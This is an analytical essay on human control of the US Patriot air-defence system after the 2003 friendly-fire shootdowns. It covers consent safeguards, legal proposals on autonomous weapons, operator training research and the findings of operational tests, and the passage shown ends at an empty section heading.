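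Outsiders can rarely tell which arrangement applies to Patriot in a particular war, because rules of engagement for current operations are normally secret. Hawley's description is almost ten years old and does not show whether commanders now approve missile engagements in advance.

### Weapon Safe

To prevent unintended launches, the Army introduced Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to engaging a track. Hawley described it in Armed Forces Journal in February 2011 as part of a five-year effort that followed his team's October 2004 report, so the Army must have introduced it between those dates.

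Hawley says Weapon Safe has the same operational effect as putting the launchers on standby, "but without the downside". He does not say what the downside is, but the F/A-18 loss suggests it was the order to ready the launchers, which released a shot even though it named no target. Under Weapon Safe, the operator consents to engaging a particular track, so readying the launchers would not by itself release a shot.

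Like standby, Weapon Safe presumably lets the software keep tracking, ranking and selecting targets, and prevents it only from firing. Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated engagements. In a letter to the editor, *Controlling armed robots* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that after 25 years of experience the Army was backing away from the fully automatic mode, "albeit slowly". The Army did not abandon that mode, and Hawley still listed it as one of Patriot's two modes in 2017.

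An extra consent step adds little delay when one missile arrives, but it can become the bottleneck in a mass attack. Suppose 40 seconds are available and the interceptor needs 15 of them to launch and reach its target, leaving the operator 25. An operator who spends five seconds comparing each track's speed and height with its label can approve fire on five tracks. Approving 25 would mean pressing the button once a second without examining any of them. Consent is therefore least likely to protect a friendly aircraft during a heavy attack.

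Hawley's accounts leave out who may switch Weapon Safe off, whether one consent can cover several tracks, and what the console shows when the operator has to decide. These details affect how well the control works. A crew facing a mass attack would have good reason to switch Weapon Safe off if allowed to, which would return the battery to the automatic mode of 2003. Showing the track's speed and height next to the consent button would make the consent step more useful.

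### Oversight before the decision

Hawley's team concluded that Patriot's problems had less to do with the design of any one piece of equipment than with the lack of a well-defined way for people to manage the air battle together. The team helped the Army revise its kill-chain procedures and test them in experiments and in the field. Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had modified the kill chain to provide more oversight of engagement decisions. He thinks the most important change may have been the acceptance that "the system is not always right".

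Hawley does not state which level of command provides the added oversight, and the level matters a lot. A battalion that compares only its own batteries' tracks could repeat the mistake made near Karbala, while a higher headquarters may have information from outside the Patriot system.

CNA lists several earlier points at which people could have used information of that kind to prevent the F/A-18 loss. Planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. The E-3's crew was not using the existing data links to build a common picture, and the Patriot unit did not discuss its engagement decision with higher headquarters, where someone might have known more. Adding a supervisor who sees only Patriot's tracks would have fixed few of these problems.

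Supervision also adds work for the tactical director, who might receive six requests at once when responsible for six batteries. If each request takes ten seconds to review, the last battery would wait a minute, longer than the missile in the example takes to fall. If the director approves requests faster to keep up, the check still takes time but adds little scrutiny.

### Fewer errors for people to catch

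Some remedies act before anyone has to make a decision. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists mitigating false tracks among the purposes of Post Deployment Build-8, a version of Patriot's hardware and software that completed its main operational test in November 2017. Unlike a human check, such software helps even a crew that would accept whatever appears on the console. But the test ended more than fourteen years after Riggs watched soldiers struggle with false missile tracks in Kuwait.

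The software addresses the cause of the F/A-18 loss only if Hawley's later account is right. If Patriot misclassified a real jet, as CNA concluded, there was no false track to remove, and Patriot needed better classification instead.

Bode and Watts point out that a filter that defines threats too precisely will miss real ones, such as a missile that flies slightly slower than the profile allows. DOT&E does not describe Patriot's method, but a common approach in radar design is to wait for more detections before declaring a track. Waiting three more seconds would let a missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second come 4.5 kilometres closer.

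Build-8 also improved Patriot's use of IFF Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, which had performed badly in Iraq. Patriot therefore had some Mode 5 capability by 2017, although DOT&E gives no date for the change from Mode 4. More reliable replies leave crews with fewer friendly aircraft to judge for themselves. In a hypothetical case where crews watch 1,000 friendly flights, cutting the share that fail to reply from one in ten to one in a hundred would reduce the number they have to judge from 100 to ten.

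Each of those ten may be in more danger than before, though, because a crew that expects friendly aircraft to answer will treat silence as stronger evidence of an enemy. Mode 5 cannot get a reply from a transponder that has lost power, which was the Tornado's most likely fault. Soldiers still have to load current codes, and allied aircraft need compatible equipment. New equipment can also make the operator's job harder, and DOT&E told the Army to fix new problems in how Build-8 worked with its operators.

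### "Positive human control" and Directive 3000.09

The idea of keeping a person in charge of such weapons predates the shootdowns. Hawley writes that automated air defences had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He cites a 1987 law against developing certain missile defences that could fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law's wording covers strategic defences that attack missiles early in flight, whereas Patriot intercepts them near the end. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect. Developers and users maintained that they had met it even if it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

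The Pentagon issued a broader policy in 2012, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, and made what Deveraux calls minor adjustments to it in 2017 and 2023. The policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

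Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Testing must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against opponents who adapt. The people responsible for the system must be able to audit it and explain how it works. The directive calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must cover the limits of the system's autonomy. These provisions match faults that the inquiries found in 2003. For example, better feedback on the batteries' mode might have kept the tactical director from ordering the launchers to ready.

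Deveraux complains that the directive gives much guidance on how to develop an autonomous weapon but little on when, where and how to use one. That gap matters for Patriot because its automatic mode is far more dangerous when the sky is full of friendly aircraft than when it contains only missiles. CNA adds that US policy treats weapons differently if they attack equipment and defend crewed platforms or installations, as much of air defence does. The directive therefore leaves room for automatic fire at missiles, and the Army's and Air Force's own rules mostly determine how much judgment a Patriot crew exercises.

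Bode and Watts think everyday practice fills such gaps. They argue that as more armed forces use air defences whose operators can do little except veto a shot, this limited role becomes an unspoken standard for acceptable human involvement. In their view, the accidents led to some changes in tactics but no serious reconsideration of whether to keep adding automation.

### Proposals for a legal minimum

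The directive was still in force in mid-2026, when several members of Congress tried to require human involvement by law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the directive's review process law and define more precisely the human judgment it requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets.

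The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

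For a system like Patriot, the rules on record-keeping may matter more than those on supervision. Operators could already supervise Patriot and intervene in 2003, but investigators lacked a record of how often operators had stopped a mistaken shot. The Senate draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and Deveraux proposes something similar, modelled on aviation mishap reporting. The draft would also have DOT&E make sure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

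In April 2026, ARI, an American policy group, proposed that Congress set a more specific minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and the law would exclude defensive systems that have to act very quickly. ARI argues that an operator with less than a few seconds can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

Five seconds would not have saved the Tornado, whose attackers already had about a minute, according to the British board. It might have helped the F/A-18, since CNA describes the system as firing a few seconds after the battalion's order. But the exclusion would probably cover defence against ballistic missiles, which Patriot crews were carrying out when they shot down that jet. ARI also regards Patriot as less worrying than weapons based on machine learning, because engineers can trace how its fixed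 rules produced a result. This helps engineers repair faults, but it did not help the operators at the time. More than twenty years later, the sources still disagree about why a missile symbol appeared on 2 April.

Any legal minimum also requires agreement on which weapons it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the existing definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A Patriot battery, for example, fits the directive's definition in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

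The defence bill had not become law by December, when Representative Mike Rogers introduced a new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes a section on standards for a newer kind of automated air defence, networked autonomous weapons that defend against small drones.

### How much control the person at the console has

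Requiring human approval assumes that the person approving a shot can judge whether it should be fired. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably, and calls the demand for dependable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He places Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground", where the machine is not reliable enough to work alone and people are bad at stepping in when it fails. He thinks occasional accidents will always be possible in such a system. Bode and Watts argue that control can become meaningless even with a person formally in charge. They want international law to require real control at the point of use, and give less weight to earlier control, such as during the weapon's development.

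CNA shares the doubt about the final decision but concludes that some of the work of preventing mistakes should happen earlier, because people also make serious mistakes when they pull the trigger themselves. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. From 2009, planners in the international force there looked for safer positions and tactics in advance, and intelligence staff established what normal activity in an area looked like, so soldiers had fewer judgments to make under fire. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission.

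CNA's other example concerns armed drones, which people control remotely using high-resolution video. One study of operations in Afghanistan found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft. CNA attributes this to a complicated command structure and poor exchange of information, which the person firing the weapon could not correct.

This evidence shows that a final human decision is not enough, but it is a weaker guide to what air defence should do instead. The Afghan force changed its guidance, training and tactics together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Ground troops could also sometimes wait or choose another tactic, which a battery under missile attack may not be able to do.

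Air defence has its own early safeguards, such as return routes that avoid the batteries, correct IFF codes and shared tracks. They are no less open to human error than a decision at the console, as the planning of the Tornado's return route showed, but there is more time to check them. A second planner can compare a route with a map of missile ranges the day before a mission, whereas a second operator may have ten seconds to question a track.

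In practice, CNA and Bode and Watts agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bode and Watts want operators to adequately understand the situation outside, and a crew in a closed shelter can do that only with the kind of shared information CNA recommends. CNA also still considers human judgment essential. They disagree about a weapon that makes fewer mistakes without a person at the last step. CNA would judge it mainly by its rate of mistaken engagements, and thinks a lower rate could be a reason to use it. Bode and Watts think states should never give up meaningful control. Better accident data could show whether an operator's consent prevents mistakes, but it would not settle that disagreement.

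Heavy missile attacks are a hard case for both positions. Even Hawley, who is as sceptical as anyone about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that they require a high level of automation. If a crew cannot judge each shot, the main human decision becomes when, where and for how long to allow automatic fire. Deveraux would count setting such limits as exercising human judgment, and describes rapid missile defence as teamwork between people and machines.

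Such a decision offers no protection if the person giving later orders does not know about it, and the tactical director apparently did not know before the F/A-18 was shot down. It would be safer to display the active mode in every shelter, end automatic fire after a set time unless a commander renews it, and keep friendly aircraft out of the area while it is on. Keeping aircraft away would disrupt many flights in a war like that of 2003, when aircraft returning to base outnumbered incoming missiles by thousands to one.

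## Training operators to question the system, and trials of such training

Before 2003, the US Army taught Patriot crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up a battery, by having them repeat fixed sequences of actions until they could do them quickly and correctly. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, argue that this is what the Army's board of inquiry meant when it criticised "rote drills". Drills suit setting up equipment because the right sequence rarely changes. But a crew that has practised only on correctly labelled tracks learns to treat a missile symbol as the cue to engage.

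Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut operator training and staffed the consoles with less experienced operators. Hawley had noted in 2007 that the Army's assignment practices tended to put newcomers in key positions at both battery and battalion level.

The Army tracks readiness through twelve "gunnery tables", which are increasingly difficult groups of tasks. Table VIII is the entry standard for an operational crew. Specialists whom the Army Research Laboratory interviewed called it a "learners permit", because such a crew can handle an air battle in which everything is what it seems but may struggle with an ambiguous one. According to Hawley and Mares, the Army's board had this standard in mind when it criticised how little training the crews had. Certification at this level therefore gave commanders little evidence that a crew could handle ambiguous situations, the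 skill that failed in 2003.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board recommended that crews practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors also encouraged trainees to query the system about a track, and taught them how to check whether the system had classified and identified it correctly. This reversed the earlier message that crews should trust the system. However, most of the changes were additions to older courses, and the Army had not adopted the new approaches that its researchers recommended.

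Crews who rehearse the Tornado and F/A-18 incidents may come to think they cover everything that can go wrong. Hawley and Mares warn that these incidents are only examples of a wider class of surprises, and that the next one may look different. After a scenario has been used about three times with the same group, trainees also recognise it and start to rely on what they remember instead of fighting the battle. Instructors also have to avoid teaching crews to mistrust everything.

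Much of the practice was still procedural a decade after the war. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) draws on interviews with 25 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and 30 in operational units and their headquarters, and on observations of two Patriot battalions training and certifying for overseas missions. The crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Situations that required a decision beyond reordering tasks came up only once or twice a day.

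In these exercises, the people running the simulation could add an unexpected event at short notice, and crews reviewed each battle afterwards. But when a crew did badly, trainers tended to rerun the same scenario or a close variation, and the crew tended to repeat the steps it already knew. Graves and colleagues concluded that the aim was to do the task right, not necessarily to understand why it was right.

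They also found that restrictive rules of engagement turned some decisions into procedures for obtaining permission. The approval rules introduced after 2003 may therefore have had a side effect, because a crew that must always ask before firing gets less practice in judging a track for itself.

### Questioning one track

Hawley does not list the steps of a query, so this example uses invented numbers. A battery's display changes a track's label from unknown to anti-radiation missile. The object is 30 kilometres away, 5,500 metres up, and descending roughly towards the radar. The operator compares the track's data with how each kind of object would probably behave.

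| Fact to check | Anti-radiation missile | Friendly jet returning to base | This track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often more than twice the speed of sound | Usually below the speed of sound | 260 metres a second, below the speed of sound |
| History | A new track, starting near the aircraft that launched it | A long track, possibly with turns | Four minutes old, with one turn |
| Course | Points at the radar | Points at an airfield or follows a return route | Three degrees to one side of the radar |
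| Height | Descending | Descending, then levelling off | Descending |
| IFF | No reply | A reply, unless the equipment or codes have failed | No reply |
| Outside reports | No friendly aircraft in that position | Another unit or a flight plan puts a jet there | Not yet known |

The descent and the missing IFF reply fit both explanations, so they should not make the operator more confident in the label. The speed counts against the label, but not decisively, because a missile slows down once its motor burns out and some types are slow throughout. The object's flight history is stronger evidence against it. At this speed, the object has flown more than 60 kilometres since the radar first detected it. If it was also on course to pass well clear of the battery before it turned, it was not flying as a missile aimed at the radar normally would.

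The operator can watch the object's course. If it keeps to its present line, it will pass about 1.6 kilometres from the radar. A missile homing on the radar should turn towards it, while a jet heading for a nearby airfield should hold its line. If the airfield lies directly behind the radar, the two courses look the same and the operator can't use them to tell a missile from a jet.

While one operator watches, the other can check that the battery has the right IFF codes and ask the battalion whether anyone has a friendly jet in that position. The crew has time for these checks because the object, at 260 metres a second, needs almost two minutes to reach the radar. That speed is also low enough to cast doubt on the label.

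A ballistic missile label can be easier for operators to contradict, because jets normally fly much slower and lower than these missiles. Ignoring air resistance, a missile fired from 300 kilometres away on the arc that needs the least speed travels at no less than about 1,200 metres a second after its motor burns out. It is still about 35 kilometres up when it is 40 kilometres from its target.

However, almost every fact in the table comes from the battery's own radar, so the comparison may not expose a false track. Graves and colleagues point out that the operator also has to collect the data through several switches, tabs and displays, which takes time. The crew then has to decide how much contradiction justifies holding fire. When the researchers discussed air battle scenarios with Patriot specialists, the specialists rarely agreed on every aspect of the reasoning, and the researchers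 found no sign of a standard method for such decisions. Two well-trained crews could therefore find the same facts about a track and act differently.

### The demonstration with an operational unit

The Army Research Laboratory wanted to change how crews learned as well as what their scenarios contained. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, its staff watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software. Hawley and Mares write that the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not perform as well as they were supposed to. Staff at a facility where crews practise with the whole kill chain similarly complained that crews often arrived needing extensive remedial training before they could use the facility, according to Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal.

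The laboratory proposed deliberate practice, many hours of hands-on work at relevant tasks with immediate feedback from an expert. This rests on a theory that experienced people under time pressure notice cues, recognise a pattern they have met before, recall what worked, and imagine carrying it out before they act. They rarely list and score options. On this theory, an operator will recognise a mislabelled jet quickly only after working through many tracks, some labelled wrongly, with someone explaining each mistake.

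Hawley and Mares divide the training into two stages. Crews first master ordinary, mostly unambiguous air battles. Instructors then make the scenarios harder and less familiar, so that crews learn to notice when a routine no longer fits. After each exercise, an instructor explains why an action was right or wrong and lets the crew repeat the parts it did poorly.

The laboratory and the Air Defense School built a demonstration of this approach and ran it with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. The demonstration used simulators separate from the battery's own equipment, prototype lessons, and expert soldiers as instructors. The team wanted to find out what such training would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it.

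Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that the results were positive on all three counts. The article contains no figures and omits the number of participants, their scores, any comparison with conventionally trained crews, and the time between training and testing. The laboratory released a separate 40-page report on the demonstration, *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (Hawley, 2007). In another paper that year, Hawley called the demonstration "a tentative first step". His published summaries support the claim that an ordinary unit can train this way and that soldiers will accept it, but they do not show how many more wrong classifications the soldiers learned to catch.

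The Army took up the equipment more readily than the teaching method. After the demonstration, units could acquire stand-alone simulators to supplement the training software built into Patriot. Halldale's *Modernize the System* describes a later table-top trainer with two 30-inch touch screens, which the Army has supplied to deployed units and the Air Defense School. But the Army did little to follow up on deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part of the reform. A crew can still repeat the same drills on a very realistic simulator. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley cites more than 50 years of military training research in which the design of the lessons often mattered more than the realism of the simulator.

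The Army's procedures help explain the uneven result. When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitors it. Hawley found no equivalent for a fault in training. After the 2006 software test, the evaluator decided it had no authority to require such a plan from the commands responsible for schools and units, so those commands could leave the problem unaddressed even if they knew about it.

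### A computer trainer for engagement decisions

The US Army Research Institute, a separate Army body that studies soldiers' behaviour and training, later tried a smaller remedy. Graves and colleagues asked 26 Patriot specialists which situations force a crew to make a difficult decision, and identified nine. These included a wrongly classified track, an order to engage a track that may be friendly, and an attack by several kinds of missile at once. They then built computer lessons around the nine situations, set in a fictional war in the south-eastern United States to keep the material unclassified.

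The training software has five lessons, which become harder and offer less help as the soldier advances. The soldier sees a series of still radar pictures and a page of facts about the mission, the enemy, the terrain, the available forces and the time remaining, then chooses a response and ranks the facts that most influenced the choice. The software compares both answers with the consensus of a panel of Patriot specialists. In the later lessons, a series of poor choices leads to disaster, after which the soldier can reconsider.

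The researchers tried the lessons with Patriot soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, who rated their own understanding and skills before and after. Their ratings rose in all eleven areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six. This is encouraging, but people who have just finished a course may feel more capable without having improved.

The software also scores soldiers on whether they agree with the specialists, who may be wrong, and it does not score speed. The lessons put all the facts on one page, while an operator in a real control station has to find them. The lessons teach soldiers to weigh conflicting facts, but a soldier who does this well at a desk might still take too long during an engagement.

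### Short courses and short postings

Both methods need training time, and the Army gives its crews little of it. Hawley and Mares use a rule of thumb from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. The rule is not based on measurements of Patriot crews, so the exact number matters less than how it compares with the practice crews get.

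One battalion they describe expected soldiers to complete basic training in the unit within 90 days of arrival, reach Table VIII within 180 days and finish Table XII within 270. At Norman's rate, even a soldier who did nothing but practise air battles would get about 1,850 hours in 270 days. Courses before arrival add some more. When Graves and colleagues did their research, enlisted Patriot operators took a 20-week course and specialist warrant officers took a 35-week one. New lieutenants had about 18 weeks, only a fraction of it on Patriot.

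Lieutenants held the senior post in every control station the researchers observed, although the warrant officers had far more experience of the system. Junior soldiers sat beside the lieutenants in a job normally meant for sergeants, and in one unit a private routinely did it.

Other organisations take longer than the American Army to prepare people. Hawley and Mares cite two examples from Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006). Israel requires at least 31 months of training and unit experience before it fully certifies an officer to run a Patriot control station. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports need 28 to 40 months. These comparisons suggest that the American Army is unusual in how quickly it declares people ready, but they don't show that longer preparation prevents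 shootdowns.

Rapid turnover then removes people as they become useful. Writing in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley attributes some of this turnover to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and some to ordinary moves, but a considerable part to the normal workings of the Army's personnel system. If each console operator stays for 18 months and takes nine months to certify, each is fully certified for half of the posting. If the two operators arrive at unrelated times, both will be fully certified only about a quarter of the time.

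Turnover also affects the teachers. Graves and colleagues report that the soldiers who train a battery's crews usually do so in addition to their main job, and that many received little preparation for it. One battery had appointed a junior enlisted soldier as a trainer, partly because of upheaval in the unit and partly for his talent for teaching. Deliberate practice depends on expert feedback, so it is hard to run in a unit that cannot keep its experts.

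For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers. The 15 interviewed as operators had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission, with eight the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9. Automation bias averaged 3.0, second from last.

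The soldiers ranked automation bias low relative to other problems, but they may still have considered it harmful. The low ranking could mean that the new message had worked and crews no longer trusted Patriot blindly. But people who trust a system too much may not notice that they do, and warrant officers, who know the system best, tended to rank the problem higher. The groups were too small for Drzymala and colleagues to compare them statistically. The top-ranked problem is serious for operator checks in any case, because Bode and Watts consider understanding the system a condition of real control.

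### The Vincennes and the Navy's response

The Navy began rethinking its own training about 15 years before the Patriot shootdowns. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. This was not friendly fire, because the plane was civilian and did not belong to an ally.

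The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But people in the ship's combat information centre called out that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, and one had earlier reported a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft. The captain acted on these spoken reports in the middle of a gun battle, with only a few minutes to decide.

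The Patriot crews in 2003 believed a wrong label on the screen. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes believed their crewmates' mistaken reports that an aircraft was descending, even though the screen was correct. Training operators only to doubt the machine could have made the 1988 mistake more likely. A habit of checking reports against the track's recorded height would have helped, because two successive readings would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

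The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which began in 1990. Its researchers worked on training for individuals and teams and on new displays. One training method taught officers to state their judgement of a track, list the evidence that did not fit and try to explain it. They then had to imagine that their judgement was wrong and find another explanation. In a second method, a team reviewed its own performance after an exercise with an instructor's help, looking at how its members had passed on information, corrected errors and supported each other.

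The researchers also developed a procedure for designing training scenarios, which Hawley and Mares adapted for Patriot. Trainers turn the skills needed for the job into specific objectives, write events that require those skills, and decide in advance what a good response would be. They then observe the crew, work out why any response fell short, and address those reasons in the debriefing. For example, to train a crew to avoid a mistake like the one made on the Vincennes, a trainer might have one person report that a climbing aircraft is descending, and record whether anybody corrects the report before the commander decides.

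The experimental displays addressed the same weakness. One plotted a track's height and range over time, so that an officer could quickly see whether an aircraft was climbing. Another showed the evidence for and against each explanation of what a track might be. A display like the second would be useful to Patriot operators, who have to piece together much of that comparison from separate tabs.

According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded from more than ten years of research that good decisions depended above all on how well people understood the situation, and that this understanding depended on technical and tactical expertise. The Navy also concluded that better displays could not make up for marginal operators. Aegis crews needed to practise decisions that went beyond routine drills, and ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

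The Navy tested its methods largely in simulators, where officers and teams fought scripted battles and observers scored their decisions and teamwork. Hawley and Mares report the conclusions but not the sample sizes or the size of any improvement. An Army trainer could learn from their summary which skills to teach, but not how many more mistakes a trained team would catch.

Army aviation researchers found that crew coordination training improved performance about as much as keeping the same aircrews together for a long time. If the same holds for air defence, such training could partly offset the harm that turnover does to Patriot crews. However, the result may not carry over, because aircrews fly their aircraft directly and often, while Patriot crews spend most of their time watching an automated system.

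The Army also borrowed the Navy's idea of a larger team. In the 2006 software test, it added a fire coordination centre to the Patriot battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, this centre would take over the decision to fire. Hawley presents the change as recognition that two people in a van could no longer manage the task. More people can bring more information and check each other's work, but the team in the Vincennes's combat information centre repeated a false report until the captain believed it.

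### From better scores to fewer accidents

Simulator trials can show that people have learned a skill and can use it in an exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what the same people will do on duty. A crew in an exercise knows that the instructor has probably hidden a surprise, and looks for it. During a deployment, the same crew may see only correct labels for weeks before a wrong one appears. The trainer also writes the lessons and the test, so the surprises in the test may resemble those in the lessons more closely than the next real failure will.

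The timing of the test matters too. The battalion whose programme Hawley and Mares describe calls air battle skills "highly perishable". Suppose conventionally trained crews stop 60 of every 100 mistaken shots in a simulator, and crews given the new training stop 80 on the last day of their course. The number that get through has halved, from 40 to 20. If the crews lose half of that gain over the next six months, 30 get through, only a quarter fewer than with conventional training. If some of the trained operators have changed jobs by then, the unit keeps even less of the benefit.

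A trial also has to test whether crews still shoot at real missiles. Graves and colleagues regard the loss of a friendly aircrew as a terrible tragedy, but write that a missile carrying a weapon of mass destruction could do far greater harm to troops or a city. If a test counted only mistaken shots, a crew that never fired would get a perfect score. A more informative trial would assign crews at random to the new or the usual training, test both groups some months later on unfamiliar scenarios, and count both the friendly aircraft they shot at and the real missiles they let through.

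## What operational tests showed after the changes

An operational test is closer to combat than a classroom trial because soldiers use the real equipment in simulated and live air battles. The Army tested four versions of Patriot's software this way between 2006 and 2017, while it was also changing its procedures and training. These tests were the best opportunity short of war to find out whether crews had become better at stopping a mistaken shot. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, repeatedly criticised the crews' training in its public summaries but did not say how many friendly aircraft the crews fired at.

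### How the tests work

US law requires the Army to test major systems before it issues them to units. Its Operational Test Command runs these tests with trained soldiers in realistic conditions, according to the U.S. Army's *Initial operational test begins on Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense System*. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the Pentagon's leadership and Congress. It approves the test plans, observes the tests and publishes a short assessment each year. Most details of a system's performance go into a separate classified report.

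To test build 8, the last of the four versions, a unit operated the system in the field in autumn 2016. From February to April 2017 crews fought simulated air battles, and in June the Army tested how well Patriot worked with other systems. Specialists also attacked Patriot's computer network. In three live-firing events between June and November, crews faced four ballistic missiles and a cruise missile, and DOT&E reports that they hit all five.

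Live firings show whether the interceptors work, but they reveal little about restraint, because the crew is supposed to destroy every target. Simulated battles are more useful for studying friendly fire. The simulator feeds artificial targets into a battery's real equipment, so soldiers see a crowded sky on their own consoles. DOT&E's assessment for 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, explains that testing a whole battalion requires such simulators because they can load Patriot with realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft.

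### Four versions of the software

| Software | Tested | Design | DOT&E's finding on operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 6 | August 2006 to early 2007 | One simulator, so one battery at a time; field phase; live firings | More work for some operators; some tasks needed expertise beyond the Army's training standard |
| Build 6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | Two linked simulators feeding two batteries and their battalion; no field phase | System too complex for operators' abilities and training |
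| Build 7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Live firings; no thorough test with other systems; many experienced operators had left the unit | Training inadequate for complex engagements |
| Build 8 | September 2016 to November 2017 | Field phase; simulated battles; test with other systems; live firings | Training still inadequate; new problems in fitting the system to its users |

The build 6 test could not reproduce the conditions in which Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, when two batteries and their headquarters reinforced each other's mistake. The Army had only one simulator in 2006, so it could put only one battery under load at a time. The results were more encouraging on isolation, which had contributed to the loss of the Tornado. In a demonstration with other air defence systems, DOT&E saw that Patriot worked with them markedly better than in 2002, although some problems remained.

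By the build 6.5 test, the Army had a second simulator, and a battalion headquarters received a combined air picture from two batteries for the first time in an operational test. The Army could in principle have staged a false missile report passing from one shelter to another, but DOT&E does not describe such a scenario. The Army left out the phase with other systems because the software had changed less than planners had expected. The test therefore provided little evidence about whether a warning from outside Patriot would reach the crew in time.

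The build 7 results are harder to interpret because the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. DOT&E found that this made the training problem worse and left soldiers' skills very uneven. The Army had also not thoroughly examined its operating procedures before the test, and the procedures crews used to engage some threats reduced the system's performance. DOT&E did not publish which procedures these were. An extra approval step could have reduced performance by delaying shots at real missiles, but so could a poor choice of interceptor.

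Build 8 was meant to improve IFF, but its IFF performed worse than build 7's in developmental tests, which check whether equipment does what its designers intended. The software sent too many interrogations, a problem already seen before the 2003 war. According to DOT&E, the Army corrected the software and planned to check the correction in the operational test.

In its final assessment, in 2018, DOT&E rated build 8 equal to or better than build 7 overall. Long-standing training shortfalls remained, however, and DOT&E found new problems in "human-systems integration", meaning how well the displays, controls and tasks suit their users. Its public summary does not describe these problems. They could have ranged from an awkward menu to a display that hid evidence that a label was wrong, and only a problem like the hidden evidence would bear directly on friendly fire.

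### What inadequate training says about the checks

DOT&E criticised the crews' preparation after all four tests, which spanned about ten years. The Army's training could have improved over that time and still fallen behind what crews needed to operate the system, because each build added functions. The build 7 unit was also unusually inexperienced, so its results may make the training look worse than it was.

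The findings also do not show that the added operator checks failed. A "complex engagement" might be a mass attack in which an overwhelmed crew lets missiles through without firing at anything friendly. A poorly trained crew could shoot at fewer friendly aircraft than before if it had to ask a better-informed headquarters for permission and was refused. But it could also press the consent button for every target the system recommended. DOT&E's public findings are compatible with either outcome.

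The test results weaken the case for relying on the operator. Weapon Safe leaves final consent to an operator, and DOT&E found that crews were not prepared enough for complex engagements, where the operator's judgement is likely to matter most.

### Mistakes like those of 2003

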